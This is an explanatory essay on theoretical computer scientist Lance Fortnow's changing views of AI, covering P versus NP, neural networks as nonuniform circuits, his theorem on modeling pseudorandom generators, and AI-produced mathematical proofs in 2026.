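# Lance Fortnow on what AI can do, what it cannot do, and how fast it is moving

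## Who is Lance Fortnow, and how have his expectations of AI changed?

Lance Fortnow is an American theoretical computer scientist at the Illinois Institute of Technology in Chicago. His field, computational complexity, studies how much time, memory or other resources any program needs to solve a given problem. He finished his doctorate at MIT in 1989 with a thesis on interactive proofs, in which a checker with limited time questions a powerful but untrustworthy prover to test whether its claims are true. A year later he, László Babai and Carsten Lund proved that a checker who can question several provers separately can verify answers to far harder problems than anyone had expected (MIP = NEXP). He wrote a popular book on the P versus NP problem, *The Golden Ticket* (2013), and served as a dean at Illinois Tech before returning to teaching and research. Since 2002 he has also written the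 blog Computational Complexity, which he now shares with Bill Gasarch of the University of Maryland. They mostly post separately, but some posts are dialogues loosely based on real conversations.

Fortnow came to AI through the P versus NP problem. For years he has asked how many of the benefits of a fast method for solving NP problems we could get from AI instead, so his forecasts are hard to understand without knowing the problem.

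### P versus NP

P versus NP is the open question whether every problem whose solutions can be checked quickly can also be solved quickly. In Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), Fortnow gives the example of the boss at Meta asking for 300 Facebook users who are all friends with each other. Checking a proposed group is easy, because a program can look up all 44,850 pairs of people in it. But the number of possible groups of 300 among three billion users has more than 2,000 digits, and nobody knows a way to find the right one that is significantly faster than trying them all.

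"Quickly" here means in polynomial time, meaning that the running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's length. P is the class of problems that a program can solve in polynomial time, and NP is the class whose solutions a program can check in polynomial time. The friends problem (when the size of the group is not fixed), coloring a map in three colors, and finding a traveling salesman's shortest tour are among tens of thousands of equivalent problems in NP. A fast method for any of them would give a fast method for all.

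Fortnow believes that P ≠ NP, but he separates this mathematical question from the practical question of what programs can solve, and his view of AI depends on that distinction. Neural networks and other programs could do well on the cases people care about even if P ≠ NP, and if P does equal NP, the algorithm could still be too slow for anyone to run.

### The forecasts of 2009 and 2022

In 2009 Fortnow surveyed the P versus NP problem for the computer science magazine *Communications of the ACM*. He wrote that if P = NP, learning would become easy, among other consequences. His argument used Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation. Given a large set of examples, such as labeled photographs, one would look for the smallest efficient program that labels them all correctly. Checking that a program fits the examples is quick, so if P = NP, finding the smallest one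 is quick too. A very small program that fits a lot of data is also likely to label new photographs correctly.

Much of what he described has arrived, although nobody has shown that P = NP. Neural networks have learned to recognize images and translate between languages without any guarantee of finding the smallest program, or anything near it, so the condition the survey gave for easy learning turned out to be sufficient but not necessary.

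Fortnow took account of this in his second article for the magazine, in January 2022. He argued that the world was heading for "Optiland", his name for a world that has most of the practical benefits of P = NP while cryptography still works. A practical algorithm for all of NP would break cryptography, because it could find a secret key whenever the key is easy to check. Being good at images and text doesn't enable a neural network to break well-designed codes.

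He also wrote that machine learning seemed unable to learn simple arithmetic, such as multiplying large numbers, a weakness he later tested in ChatGPT in 2023. His "dream task" was to give an AI system one of his research papers, with its informal proofs, and have the system fill in the details and verify the result. He wrote that this was still a long way off.

Mathematicians normally publish informal proofs, which skip whatever an expert reader can supply. For a formal proof, the user writes both the theorem and its proof in a programming language like Lean, and a computer checks that every step follows from the axioms or from results already proved. This guarantees only the theorem as stated in the code. In an October 2026 post on Computational Complexity, Gasarch warned that someone may translate a theorem into Lean incorrectly, in which case Lean verifies a different theorem from the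 one intended.

About four and a half years later, in August 2026, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* announced ten results on problems that had seen no progress on the main question for at least a decade. OpenAI's model had also formalized its own arguments in Lean. This isn't quite the task Fortnow dreamed of, because these weren't his papers. But the model had turned informal arguments into checked ones, the step he had thought remote, and had done so on harder material than he had asked for.

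### Late 2025: a good assistant and a modest mathematician

As late as December 2025, Fortnow was more impressed with AI as a writer than as a mathematician. In *Complexity Year in Review* (2025), on the blog Computational Complexity, he said he had asked Claude, Anthropic's model, to write a review of the blog's year, and he called the results "scarily good". A month earlier, every model he tried had missed the fact that the Miller-Rabin algorithm, a standard test for prime numbers, can also find factors of Carmichael numbers, the rare composites that fool a simpler test. He invited Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to train on his post about this.

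On 11 December he set out why research might be harder for AI than competitions. AI had reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad that year, but had "only contributed modestly" to finding new theorems. He attributed this to training data. The internet is full of text and video on how to solve competition problems, whereas a research paper usually contains little more than theorems and proofs, without the false starts. Fortnow had sometimes spent weeks on a theorem and written up only the last day's work. He suggested that one could equip every mathematician with a camera and record all the ideas that fail, but even this would probably fall short, since most breakthroughs happen inside people's heads and mathematicians can rarely explain them afterwards. The remaining option was for AI to do what people do and go through a long apprenticeship of "learning from endless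 failure".

This was a reasonable description of 2025, but it was out of date about two months into 2026. In February, a challenge called First Proof gave entrants a week to have their models solve ten research-level questions, which mathematicians had picked because they were unlikely to be in the training data. The models solved more than half, with varying amounts of human help, according to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026).

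Meanwhile Fortnow had found a use for AI in his own work. He had collected several "little theorems", true and mildly interesting but too small for a respectable conference, and had left many of them unwritten. One concerned S2P, a class of problems in which two competing players each give a string to a referee who works in polynomial time. If the right answer is yes, the first player has a string that beats every string the second could submit, and if the answer is no, the second player has one that beats every string from the first. Fortnow knew that finding the winning string is exactly as hard as solving the search problems that always have a solution and whose solutions a program can check with the help of an NP solver, but he had never found a good place to put this result.

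In a post of 24 November on Computational Complexity, Fortnow noted that people still frowned on papers written mostly by AI, and suggested an exception for papers that nobody would otherwise write. A philosopher, Eamon Duede, had argued in a talk that a flood of minor papers would be bad for science. Fortnow was less sure. He thought it better to get the results out and sort them later, probably with the same AI. He then had AI write up the S2P result as a short paper, *Search versus Decision for S2P*, and likened the experience to working with a graduate student, a comparison in which the theorem is still the adviser's.

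### October 2026

By the following autumn, AI was increasingly proving the theorems itself. In early October, Fortnow drafted a post about researchers who were using AI to settle questions he had left open. One came from page 40 of his 1989 thesis, where he had asked for an oracle separating one prover from several. An oracle is an imaginary black box, and given access to this one, a checker with several provers could verify things that a checker with only one could not. He had wondered about another question in the 1990s. A new paper contained the tool to answer it, and he saw how the argument would go, but the details would have taken him a long time, so he had Claude write them up.

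On the evening of 6 October, before Fortnow could publish his draft, OpenAI released a large set of results from an unreleased internal model. He posted the draft the next day with a new opening, in which he called its original subject "far less important". He wrote that OpenAI had released 722 manuscripts solving 372 major open problems. If the proofs held up, he said, theoretical computer science had made more progress in 24 hours than in the previous three decades, and it would be a day "we will never forget". He also cautioned that nobody had fully verified the proofs, that the model had solved under 10% of the problems it was given, and that nothing in the release brought P versus NP any closer.

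Fortnow's numbers are roughly right, but he overstates what the papers achieved. The company's announcement, OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, gives no count of manuscripts, but Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) confirms 722 papers on 372 problems. OpenAI withdrew three of them on 7 October over a sign error, which broke an argument in one paper and a construction that two others relied on. Two weeks later Fortnow referred to 712 papers, and the three withdrawals explain only part of the drop from 722. His figure of under 10% also fits, since TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reports about 4,000 attempted problems, and 372 is 9.3% of that. But "solving" is too strong for the whole set. According to Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More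 Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026), OpenAI says the results either resolve open problems or make substantial progress on them.

Each result took little effort. Almost all came from a single AI agent working from a single prompt, and OpenAI said the average result took about as much computing as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, its premium product.

Fortnow's remark about three decades referred only to theoretical computer science, and he had Claude build a web page to sort that part of the release. The page, *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), lists 40 groups of results in the field, from 73 papers. One group proves the Unique Games Conjecture, which determines how close to the best answer an efficient algorithm can get for many optimization problems if P ≠ NP. Another proves that L = RL = BPL, meaning that random choices give no extra power to algorithms with very little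 memory.

Matrix multiplication allows a direct comparison because progress is measured by one number, the exponent ω in the roughly n^ω operations needed to multiply two n × n matrices. Gasarch described the history in a post on 25 October.

| Year | Upper bound on ω |
| --- | --- |
| 1969 | 2.807 |
| 1990 | 2.376 |
| 2024 | 2.37134 |
| August 2026 (Google DeepMind) | 2.37118 |
| October 2026 (OpenAI) | 2.25 |

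From 1990 to August 2026, people and programs together cut the exponent by about 0.005. The October result cut it by 0.12, at first only for matrices of complex numbers, though others soon extended it. On this problem, Fortnow's comparison is, if anything, an understatement. It is harder to assess for the field as a whole, because the same three decades also produced a polynomial-time test for prime numbers and Babai's fast algorithm for deciding whether two networks have the same structure, and there is no common scale for adding up such results. Fortnow was giving a specialist's first reaction, within a day, to papers that hardly anyone had read.

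Fortnow's next post to age badly, on 15 October, tried to explain why some of the papers, including the one on L = RL = BPL, had come without Lean proofs. His example was a theorem by Clemens Lautemann about algorithms that make random choices and rarely err. Lautemann took the set of random strings that lead the algorithm to answer yes, and asked whether a modest number of shifted copies of that set can cover all possible strings. They can when the right answer is yes, because the set then contains nearly every string, but they can't when the right answer is no, because the set is then too small. So "yes" is equivalent to a short logical statement: there exist shifts such that every string falls in at least one copy.

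Claude put the probability argument into Lean with little trouble, though very short inputs needed separate treatment. The difficulty was a step so obvious that Fortnow had left it out when he presented the proof in 2025. If a computer can run the original test in polynomial time, then it can also shift a string, run the test on each shifted version and combine the answers in polynomial time. No human reader would ask for a proof of that, but Lean requires one, down to the workings of an idealized machine. Fortnow expected this burden to become far worse for bigger theorems. After he drafted the post but before he published it, OpenAI released a Lean proof of L = RL = BPL, and he added a note that readers could "maybe ignore this whole post".

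Fortnow had less patience with complaints that the papers were badly written. He replied on 21 October that human proofs are often badly written too, especially in early versions. As a new graduate student in 1985, he had spent many hours decoding a handwritten manuscript by Johan Håstad. When he began explaining the details, his adviser, Michael Sipser, stopped him and asked for the intuition instead, and Fortnow "had nothing". He thought Claude was perhaps weaker than OpenAI's model at proving theorems but better at writing them up, and he had asked Claude for a more readable version of the Unique Games proof.

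On 4 November Fortnow returned to his 2022 article, beginning with an old joke. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars for each of seven problems, including P versus NP, and complexity theorists said that a proof of P = NP would win all seven million. The joke has a serious basis, because a computer can check a formal proof quickly. Finding a proof of reasonable length is therefore an NP problem, and a practical algorithm for NP would find proofs for the other six problems. By November 2026 AI had produced a formal proof for one of those six, on the Navier-Stokes equations of fluid flow, without such an algorithm.

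Fortnow then quoted his own passage about the dream task and wrote that he had "failed to imagine" that in less than five years AI models would find proofs themselves as well as fill in the details of his own. He had given up predicting what AI would prove next, except that he still thought P versus NP was beyond it. Optiland had come closer than he expected, and he was running out of examples of practical problems that still needed P = NP. He asked his readers what, apart from breaking codes, anyone could do with P = NP that they couldn't already do by other means.

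## Why does he think neural networks are so powerful, and where do they fall short?

In February 2023, about ten weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT, Fortnow asked it to multiply 866739766 by 745762645. ChatGPT answered 647733560997969470, but the correct product is 646382140418841070. In Computational Complexity's *Why Can't Little Chatty Do Math?* (2023), he wrote that the answer "passes the smell test", since it has the right number of digits and begins and ends correctly. Those parts are easy to get right because the last two digits of a product depend only on the last two digits of each factor, and a rough estimate usually gives the first two. A digit in the middle can depend on nine products of single digits, plus the carries from the right.

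Fortnow looked to complexity theory for an explanation. A circuit is a fixed network of simple gates that computes a function for inputs of one length, and its depth is the number of layers of gates. Neural networks correspond roughly to TC0, the problems that polynomial-size circuits of constant depth can solve with threshold gates. A threshold gate outputs 1 when enough of its inputs are 1, much like an artificial neuron. Constant depth means that circuits for longer inputs can have more gates within the same fixed limit on layers.

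He wrote that, as far as he knew, nobody had shown multiplication to be in TC0. Readers told him it is and pointed to a 2002 paper by William Hesse, Eric Allender and David Mix Barrington. Fortnow apologized to the three and corrected the post.

The correction rules out his explanation. Shallow circuits for multiplication exist, so constant depth can't be why ChatGPT failed at it. ChatGPT had the wrong weights, the numbers that set how strongly each neuron responds to each input. Training adjusts the weights in small steps to reduce the error on examples, and it isn't guaranteed to find a good circuit even when one exists.

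His second test, on addition, supports the same conclusion. Addition is in TC0, but ChatGPT still got one digit of the sum wrong. Adding is easy from right to left, but ChatGPT writes from left to right, so it has to work out the carries before it starts writing. Adding 1 to 99,999, for example, changes the first digit. A shallow circuit can work out the carries by checking, for every position at once, whether some position further right produces a carry and every position in between passes it along. Fortnow thought this trick was "probably hard to learn". But one reader mentioned a network that had learned in training to add modulo a fixed number by turning the addition into multiplication of complex numbers.

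He also suggested that if AI could learn to multiply, it might learn to factor, because deep learning can often invert the functions it learns. This argument was weaker, because people have long had fast methods for multiplication, and these haven't given anyone a fast way to factor.

ChatGPT could write a correct program for multiplying the two numbers. It gave its earlier wrong answer as the program's output, but when Fortnow ran the code he got the right one. He suggested that a later version might recognize a math question, write a program and run it, though he called this "probably too dangerous" because the code might be malicious. A safer option was to have it call an outside math engine such as WolframAlpha. Models now routinely write and run code. In October 2026 an OpenAI model found a new multiplication algorithm. Gasarch explained on Computational Complexity that it needs slightly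 fewer than the n log n steps that two mathematicians had conjectured in 1971 and others had achieved in 2019, but the saving is far too small to matter in practice.

### Trained weights as nonuniformity

By October 2025 Fortnow was more interested in how much neural networks could do. In *AI and the Power of Nonuniform Circuits* (Computational Complexity, 2025), he started from the fact that any polynomial-time program has an equivalent family of circuits, one for each input length n, each with at most n^c gates for some fixed c.

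The reverse doesn't hold, because the circuit for length 100 may be unrelated to the circuit for length 101. As an extreme example, we can number all computer programs and have the circuit for length n ignore its input and output 1 if the nth program eventually halts, and 0 if it runs forever. Each circuit is trivial because it always outputs the same bit, but Alan Turing proved that no program can compute all of those bits.

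Complexity theorists call this freedom nonuniformity. Each input length can have its own circuit, and no single program has to produce them all. P/poly is the class of problems that polynomial-size circuits can solve under this rule. One can also picture a polynomial-time program that receives a string of advice that depends only on the input's length.

Fortnow had long considered nonuniformity a technicality. The usual algorithms for sorting or finding shortest paths work unchanged on twenty items or twenty million. Advice can replace random choices, because for each input length some fixed set of random bits works on every input, but pseudorandom generators could probably replace them too.

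Neural networks changed his mind. Training a network takes months, but the trained network runs quickly on each new input. Fortnow regards the trained weights as the nonuniform part, since the network needs them and nobody could recompute them for every input.

He added that nobody can prove much about the limits of such circuits. NEXP, the class of problems whose solutions a program can check in exponential time, is far larger than NP, yet nobody has proved that it contains even one problem outside nonuniform TC0. Fortnow would be astonished if TC0 contained all of NEXP, or even all of P, but he concluded that nonuniform circuits are "far more powerful than we would ever have expected".

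The gap in knowledge remained after the flood of AI-generated proofs in October 2026, and his *OpenAI Math Collection* lists no result that closes it. The known lower bounds are tiny even for circuits of unlimited depth. *A Little Derandomization Goes a Long Way* (Chukhin, Gajulapalli and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best lower bound for any problem in P is about 3.5n gates. For E^NP, the class of problems solvable in exponential time with the help of an NP solver, the best bound was a constant times n gates until OpenAI refuted the exponential-time hypothesis, the conjecture that the satisfiability problem 3-SAT needs time exponential in the number of variables. The refutation raised the bound to a constant times n√(log n), but nobody has yet proved a bound of n log n.

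All of this means only that nobody can rule out that circuits are powerful. The evidence that they are comes from what networks do in practice, and it supports a narrower conclusion, that circuits of manageable size exist for many tasks people care about, including translation and programming. A commenter on Fortnow's post thought the more important news was that such circuits can be found. The commenter said networks had so far solved only problems that people can solve too, and suggested that when a TC0 circuit exists, perhaps some algorithm can find it or come close. That describes the successes well, but ChatGPT's failures at multiplication are a counterexample to the general claim.

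Another commenter asked why Fortnow assumed constant depth, given that each new frontier model seemed to have more layers than the last. Someone, apparently Fortnow, replied that it is hard to match asymptotic theory to real systems, but that the recent trend was toward shallower and wider networks, which are easier to train in parallel. "Shallow" here still meant hundreds of layers. This doesn't fully answer the objection, because if developers add layers whenever they want a model to handle longer or harder inputs, the depth isn't constant.

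Readers also criticized the nonuniformity itself. One thought it was interesting only if the circuits behave drastically differently for different input sizes. Someone replied that GPT-4 does differ drastically from GPT-3, more than a circuit for multiplying large numbers differs from one for small numbers. Another reader, who had thought about the question for about a decade, pointed out that advice in complexity theory is specific to one problem and one input length. A language model uses a single large store of information for all sorts of problems and lengths, and it can write programs with loops, which work at any length.

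Fortnow later defended the idea by arguing that training takes far longer than using the network, that the weights are a compressed record of the training data, and that new weights make the network compute differently and get better results. He also calculates that a frontier model has about a trillion weights and reads up to about a million tokens (words or pieces of words), so the size of the advice is roughly the square of the input length, which is comfortably polynomial. He admits that this comparison needs care, because "polynomial" describes growth and a single model has only one maximum length. I think the analogy works best for the long training time and least well for the requirement that advice be specific to an input length.

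### Complexity as chance

This defense comes from Fortnow's *How Does Machine Learning Manage Complexity?* (2026), a paper he posted in April after a research visit to Oxford. In it, he argues that a network can model a world whose workings are too complicated for it to compute by treating whatever it can't compute as random. In Computational Complexity's *Machine Learning and Complexity* (2026), he compares this to a coin flip, which people call random because working out the physics would be too hard.

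To prove something about this, he needs a mathematical description of a trained model. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token. If the tokens are just 0 and 1, the probability of the string 101 is the probability of starting with 1, times the probability of 0 after 1, times the probability of 1 after 10. The predictions thus determine a probability for every string.

Fortnow calls a distribution computable if there is a fast way to add up the probabilities of all strings up to any given one in alphabetical order. He proves that this is equivalent to a fast way to compute the next-bit predictions. For example, the total for three-bit strings up to 101 is the probability of starting with 0, plus the probability of 100, plus that of 101. The total for a string of n bits never needs more than n + 1 such terms.

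A distribution is sampleable if a fast program can turn random bits into outputs with the right probabilities. Every computable distribution is sampleable, but some sampleable distributions are not computable if one-way functions exist, which are easy to compute and hard to invert. If f is such a function, a program can easily choose x at random and output f(x) followed by x, but anyone who could start from f(x) and fill in the rest would have inverted f. A chatbot has to start from a prompt and fill in the rest, which is one of Fortnow's reasons for modeling it as a computable distribution.

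The next difficulty is that a network has only about a hundred layers, too few to carry out every polynomial-time computation in one pass. But a reasoning model can write down intermediate results and continue from them. A Turing machine is the simple idealized computer that Turing defined in 1936, and a very shallow circuit can compute its next state from its current one. A network that writes out one state after another can therefore simulate any polynomial-time program while keeping only the latest state. It can also write a program and run it, as Fortnow suggested in 2023. So the model in the paper is P/poly, whereas in the October post it was TC0.

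Fortnow also requires every possible output to have at least some minimum probability, which can be exponentially small. Neural networks satisfy this because their last step, the softmax function, turns scores into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing by the total, so none of the probabilities is ever zero.

### What the best model of a pseudorandom generator looks like

To measure how well a model μ fits a true distribution D, Fortnow uses the Kullback-Leibler divergence:

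KL(D‖μ) = the average of log₂(D(x)/μ(x)) over strings x drawn from D

The divergence between D and μ is zero only when the two distributions are identical. Otherwise it is the average number of extra bits needed to record samples from D with a code designed for μ. Standard training minimizes this divergence plus a quantity that depends only on D, so lower error means lower divergence. Fortnow also derives this goal from Occam's razor, the principle behind his 2009 forecast. The best explanation of the data minimizes the divergence plus the length of the model's description, and for a neural network the number of weights largely fixes that length in advance.

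His main theorem applies this to a cryptographic pseudorandom generator, a function that stretches a short random seed into a longer string that no polynomial-size circuit can reliably tell from a truly random one. Suppose a function stretches 10-bit seeds into distinct 20-bit strings. It reaches only 1,024 of the 1,048,576 possible strings, each with probability 1/1,024. The uniform distribution gives each of those strings probability 1/1,048,576, which is 1,024 times too small, so its divergence from the true distribution is log₂ 1,024 = 10 bits. In general, when different seeds give different outputs, the divergence is the output length minus the seed length.

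Let D be the output distribution of a pseudorandom generator on strings of length n, and let U be the uniform distribution. Fortnow proves that if a model μ of the kind he describes fits D at least as well as U does, then KL(U‖μ) is negligible, meaning it eventually falls below 1/n^c for every constant c. So the best efficient model of the generator is almost exactly a series of fair coin flips, even though the generator's actual output is far from uniform.

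The theorem doesn't cover the ten-bit example, because a generator with such short seeds isn't pseudorandom. A lookup table of its 1,024 strings takes only 20,480 bits and fits the output perfectly, and a small circuit could use the same table to tell the generator's output from random strings. With 256-bit seeds, the table would need about 10^77 rows. Storing a million of them would hardly help, because a new output would almost never be in the table. For the theorem to apply, the seed has to grow fast enough with n that the number of outputs eventually exceeds every polynomial.

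The proof uses the function f(x) = log₂(2^(−n)/μ(x)), which measures how much less likely a string x is under the model than under uniform randomness.

- Averaged over the generator's output, f equals KL(D‖μ) − KL(D‖U). This is zero or less, because the model fits at least as well as U.
- Averaged over truly random strings, f equals KL(U‖μ), which is never negative.

Since μ is computable, a small circuit can compute f, and the minimum probability keeps f from getting too large. If the two averages differed noticeably, f would give a test that distinguishes the generator from true randomness, and no such test exists. So KL(U‖μ) must be negligible. Fortnow also shows that the model must be close to uniform in the ordinary statistical sense even without the minimum probability. ChatGPT helped him with that proof, and he checked it himself.

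A model can approximate a pseudorandom generator even when the generator's output diverges from uniform by hundreds of bits. The model misses all of the structure that makes the output non-uniform, but no efficient test of the output could detect the mistake. A reader of his blog took the theorem to mean that the generator must be statistically close to uniform, which isn't quite right.

I see two main limits to what this explains. The first is that a pseudorandom generator is an extreme case, with no structure that an efficient model could use, whereas language has plenty. The blog post *Paper Review* partly addresses this with a more general version of the theorem. It presents this version as a paraphrase, but Fortnow's own theorem covers only the uniform case. The same proof works with any efficiently computable distribution in place of U, provided that no efficient test can tell it from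 D and that it has a suitable minimum probability. For example, if the data were simple structured text with encrypted passages, the best model would learn the structured text and treat the encrypted passages as noise. But this assumes that a suitable distribution exists, which nobody has shown for ordinary language.

The other limit is that the theorem describes the best model without showing that training will find it. Fortnow gives an example where no efficient training method could. The training data are pairs of encrypted messages and their originals, produced by a cipher such as AES with a fixed secret key. A model with the key stored in its weights could predict the originals perfectly by decrypting the messages. But a training method that efficiently found such a model from the pairs would have broken the cipher. As with multiplication in 2023, a good circuit exists but is hard to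 find, though here the security of the cipher guarantees the difficulty.

Fortnow calls the paper a first step toward explaining how machine learning makes Optiland possible. In December 2026 he still wrote on Computational Complexity that "we have no real idea of why neural nets have the power they do".

### Rice's theorem

He doesn't think this opacity is special to neural networks, and compares them with Turing machines, which are also impossible to understand in general. The relevant result is Rice's theorem, which he also uses against talk of AI desires. It covers any property of what a program computes that some programs have and others lack, such as whether the program ever outputs 7. For any such property, no program can correctly decide for every program whether it has that property.

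If someone had a perfect test for whether a program ever outputs 7, they could use it to tell whether any program P halts. They could remove P's output, which doesn't affect whether it halts, and then have it output 7 when it finishes. The new program would output 7 exactly when P halts, so the test would solve the halting problem, which Turing proved impossible.

The comparison is fair within limits, but Rice's theorem only rules out a method that works for every program. Engineers regularly prove things about particular programs, though usually ones written with a clear structure, and trained weights don't come with one. The theorem also doesn't strictly apply to a single pass through a fixed network, which has finitely many possible inputs, so in principle one could try them all. With a context of a million tokens, that would take far too much computation, but a researcher who finds structure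 in a particular network may be able to avoid the exhaustive search.

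## What mathematics does he think AI will not do?

Fortnow's early doubts were about AI's creativity. He based them on an argument he made on the blog Computational Complexity in December 2025 that models can't learn to do research from papers that leave out failed attempts, and that filming mathematicians probably wouldn't be enough either.

Fortnow's premise still holds, but the results of October 2026 refute his conclusion. Papers leave out as many failures as before, and nobody put cameras on mathematicians, yet OpenAI's model solved or made progress on hundreds of open problems. Models evidently didn't need the missing data. They may have learned from their own failures instead, which Fortnow suggested as the remaining route, since a model can produce false starts and a checker such as Lean can reject them.

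Some of the October papers also contain ideas that specialists hadn't expected. One concerns the number of colors needed to color the plane so that no two points exactly one unit apart share a color. People had used a network of 1,581 points, later cut to 509, to show that four colors aren't enough. OpenAI's model ruled out five as well. It proved that any valid five-coloring would yield one whose color regions are, in a weak sense, regular enough to measure, and then that no such coloring exists. When Gasarch first heard about the result, he assumed that the model had searched for a bigger network. Others had studied measurable colorings, but he wrote on Computational Complexity that using them to settle the question for all colorings was new.

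The proof of the Unique Games Conjecture is another example. Dana Moshkovitz of the University of Texas at Austin had worked on the conjecture since about 2009. On the night of the release, she texted her husband, the complexity theorist Scott Aaronson, that the proof "invents a completely new bizarre code". A code here is a redundant way of writing a solution that lets a checker detect errors by reading a few symbols. After weeks of study, she described the code more calmly in a talk abstract that Aaronson (2026) reproduced in *Talk by Dana Moshkovitz*. She still considered it new, but called it "Hadamard with a noise test", after a code the field has used for decades.

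By late November Fortnow had changed his view of what AI can't do. In a dialogue with Gasarch that loosely follows a real dinner conversation, he says that some proofs are so beautiful that they are like art, and that "AI might make a good mathematician but a great artist it is not." He also says that AI may soon suggest research questions and student projects, which many mathematicians would count among the more creative parts of their job. He still denies that AI can produce beautiful proofs, but a proof doesn't have to be beautiful to settle a conjecture.

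### The P versus NP forecast

Fortnow's firmest forecast is about his own field. In *Respect the P v NP Problem*, posted on the blog Computational Complexity on 10 June 2026, he wrote that he didn't believe he would see a proof settling P versus NP in his lifetime "by man or machine", even if the two worked together. He repeated this on the blog on 3 December and said he would be happy to be wrong.

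Fortnow based part of his June argument on AI's record, and later results have weakened that part. He wrote that for every proof by AI there were hundreds of problems on which it had made no progress. By October OpenAI's model was succeeding on about one problem in eleven. He also saw "a huge chasm" between the combinatorial conjectures of Paul Erdős, which AI had begun to settle, and the Millennium problems. AI settled two Millennium problems in the next six months, Navier-Stokes in September and the Riemann hypothesis in November. The December post uses neither argument and relies on the difficulty of P versus NP itself.

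To prove P ≠ NP, one has to rule out every efficient algorithm, including those that don't resemble a search. Fortnow's example is a rule that Gasarch made up for finding k people who are all friends. It uses a square table with a 1 for each pair of friends and a 0 everywhere else, and the table's eigenvalues, which are numbers that reflect its structure. If the pth and qth eigenvalues differ by more than 1/k for some primes p and q, the rule's answer is that the group exists.

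The rule is wrong, and an example with three people is enough to show it. If Ann and Carl are both friends with Bob but not with each other, the eigenvalues are √2, 0 and −√2. The second and third differ by about 1.4, which is more than 1/3, so under the rule there should be three mutual friends, but there aren't. A proof of P ≠ NP, however, has to refute infinitely many such rules at once, including the ones nobody has thought of.

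In December he made the same point using neural networks, writing that a proof would have to show that every possible set of weights fails. P ≠ NP requires slightly less, because it concerns single programs that work at every input length. A proof would only need to show that the weights such a program could produce fail. Showing that all weights fail at all lengths would prove the stronger statement that NP is not contained in P/poly.

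### Relativization and the missing technique

Complexity theorists have ways to reason about all programs at once, such as simulation and diagonalization. In a simulation, one program runs another step by step. Diagonalization goes through a list of all programs and builds a problem on which each of them gives at least one wrong answer. Fortnow says these methods can't settle P versus NP because of relativization.

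Suppose every program can query the same oracle, the imaginary black box from his thesis question. A simulator can pass along the simulated program's queries, so an argument that uses only simulation and diagonalization holds for every oracle. But some oracles make P = NP and others make P ≠ NP, as Gasarch recalls in Computational Complexity's *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts* (2026). If the oracle is powerful enough to do the search itself, finding a solution is as easy as checking one. If it instead hides one marked string among the 2^n strings of length n, a program can check a string with one query but may need about 2^n queries to find the marked one. An argument that holds for every oracle would have to give the same answer in both cases, so it can't settle whether P = NP.

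This rules out only some kinds of proof. MIP = NEXP, which Fortnow proved with Babai and Lund, doesn't relativize, so ways around the barrier have existed since about 1990. He thinks the other approaches have stalled too. Circuit complexity, proof complexity (which studies how long proofs must be) and algebraic geometry have all "gotten bogged down well below the full power of polynomial-time". He concluded in Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026) that the problem "requires new techniques that AI won't come up with on its own".

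The coloring argument and the Unique Games code make it hard to maintain that AI never finds new techniques. Fortnow's December version is easier to defend because it is about how much remains to be done. He compares pointing language models at P versus NP to "getting many cavemen working together to get to the moon", since there is too much to do on the way. We can't infer from a few new ideas in October how many more this problem needs.

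### What his readers objected

One reader of the June post found the argument about infinitely many algorithms unconvincing, because the proof that no program solves the halting problem also has to rule out infinitely many algorithms, including very slow ones, and is still short. Another reader replied that having no time limit makes that proof easier.

The reply is correct. Turing's proof is a diagonalization, and a time-limited version of it shows that some problems need exponential time. The program that solves such a problem has enough time to run each polynomial-time program and then do the opposite. Nobody knows how to do this with a problem in NP, and relativization shows that diagonalization alone won't be enough. So having infinitely many programs to rule out is no obstacle when a suitable method exists, and Fortnow's case depends on there being no such method.

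The same reader suggested that the shortest proof might combine ideas from three or four distant areas of mathematics, and that AI could be expert in all of them even if perhaps no person is. In September, under Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026), another reader asked why a proof couldn't just mix familiar ideas cleverly. Fortnow answered that a proof would have to be surprising "because the usual tools won't work".

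That doesn't fully answer the question, because known barriers rule out only particular kinds of argument, not every combination of existing mathematics. A commenter gave a better answer by asking where an AI would start. The commenter wrote that people had already found a promising path for Navier-Stokes, which many agents could be sent to explore, but that nobody knows of one for P versus NP.

### The exponential-time hypothesis

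Since June, AI has settled two questions that sound close to P versus NP. One was the exponential-time hypothesis (ETH), which Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi introduced in 1999. It concerns 3-SAT, the problem of setting n variables to true or false so that every clause in a list is true. Each clause is an OR of three variables or their negations. Trying every setting takes about 2^n steps. ETH was the conjecture that any algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least 2^(cn) steps for some fixed c greater than zero.

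On 26 October OpenAI announced an algorithm that takes roughly 2^(O(n log log n/√(log n))) steps. The exponent eventually falls below cn for every fixed c > 0, which refutes the hypothesis. The next day Anthropic's *A 2^(o(n)) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) also refuted it, using an algorithm that an internal Claude model had found. Both algorithms can even count the solutions.

This is still very far from polynomial time. For a million variables, using base-2 logarithms, an algorithm that takes n³ steps has exponent 3 log n, which is about 60. The new exponent is about 970,000 if we set the hidden constant to 1. Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026) note in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* that a weaker hypothesis remains plausible, namely that no algorithm for 3-SAT gets the exponent down to n^(1−ε) for any constant ε above zero.

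Fortnow also pointed out on 28 October that the speedup doesn't carry over to all of NP. The natural translation of the traveling salesman problem into satisfiability needs a variable for each city at each position in the tour, or n² variables for n cities. The running time would then have an exponent slightly smaller than n², which is much worse than the exponent of n in the best direct algorithm. To get subexponential algorithms for all of NP this way, the exponent for 3-SAT would have to grow more slowly than any fixed power of n.

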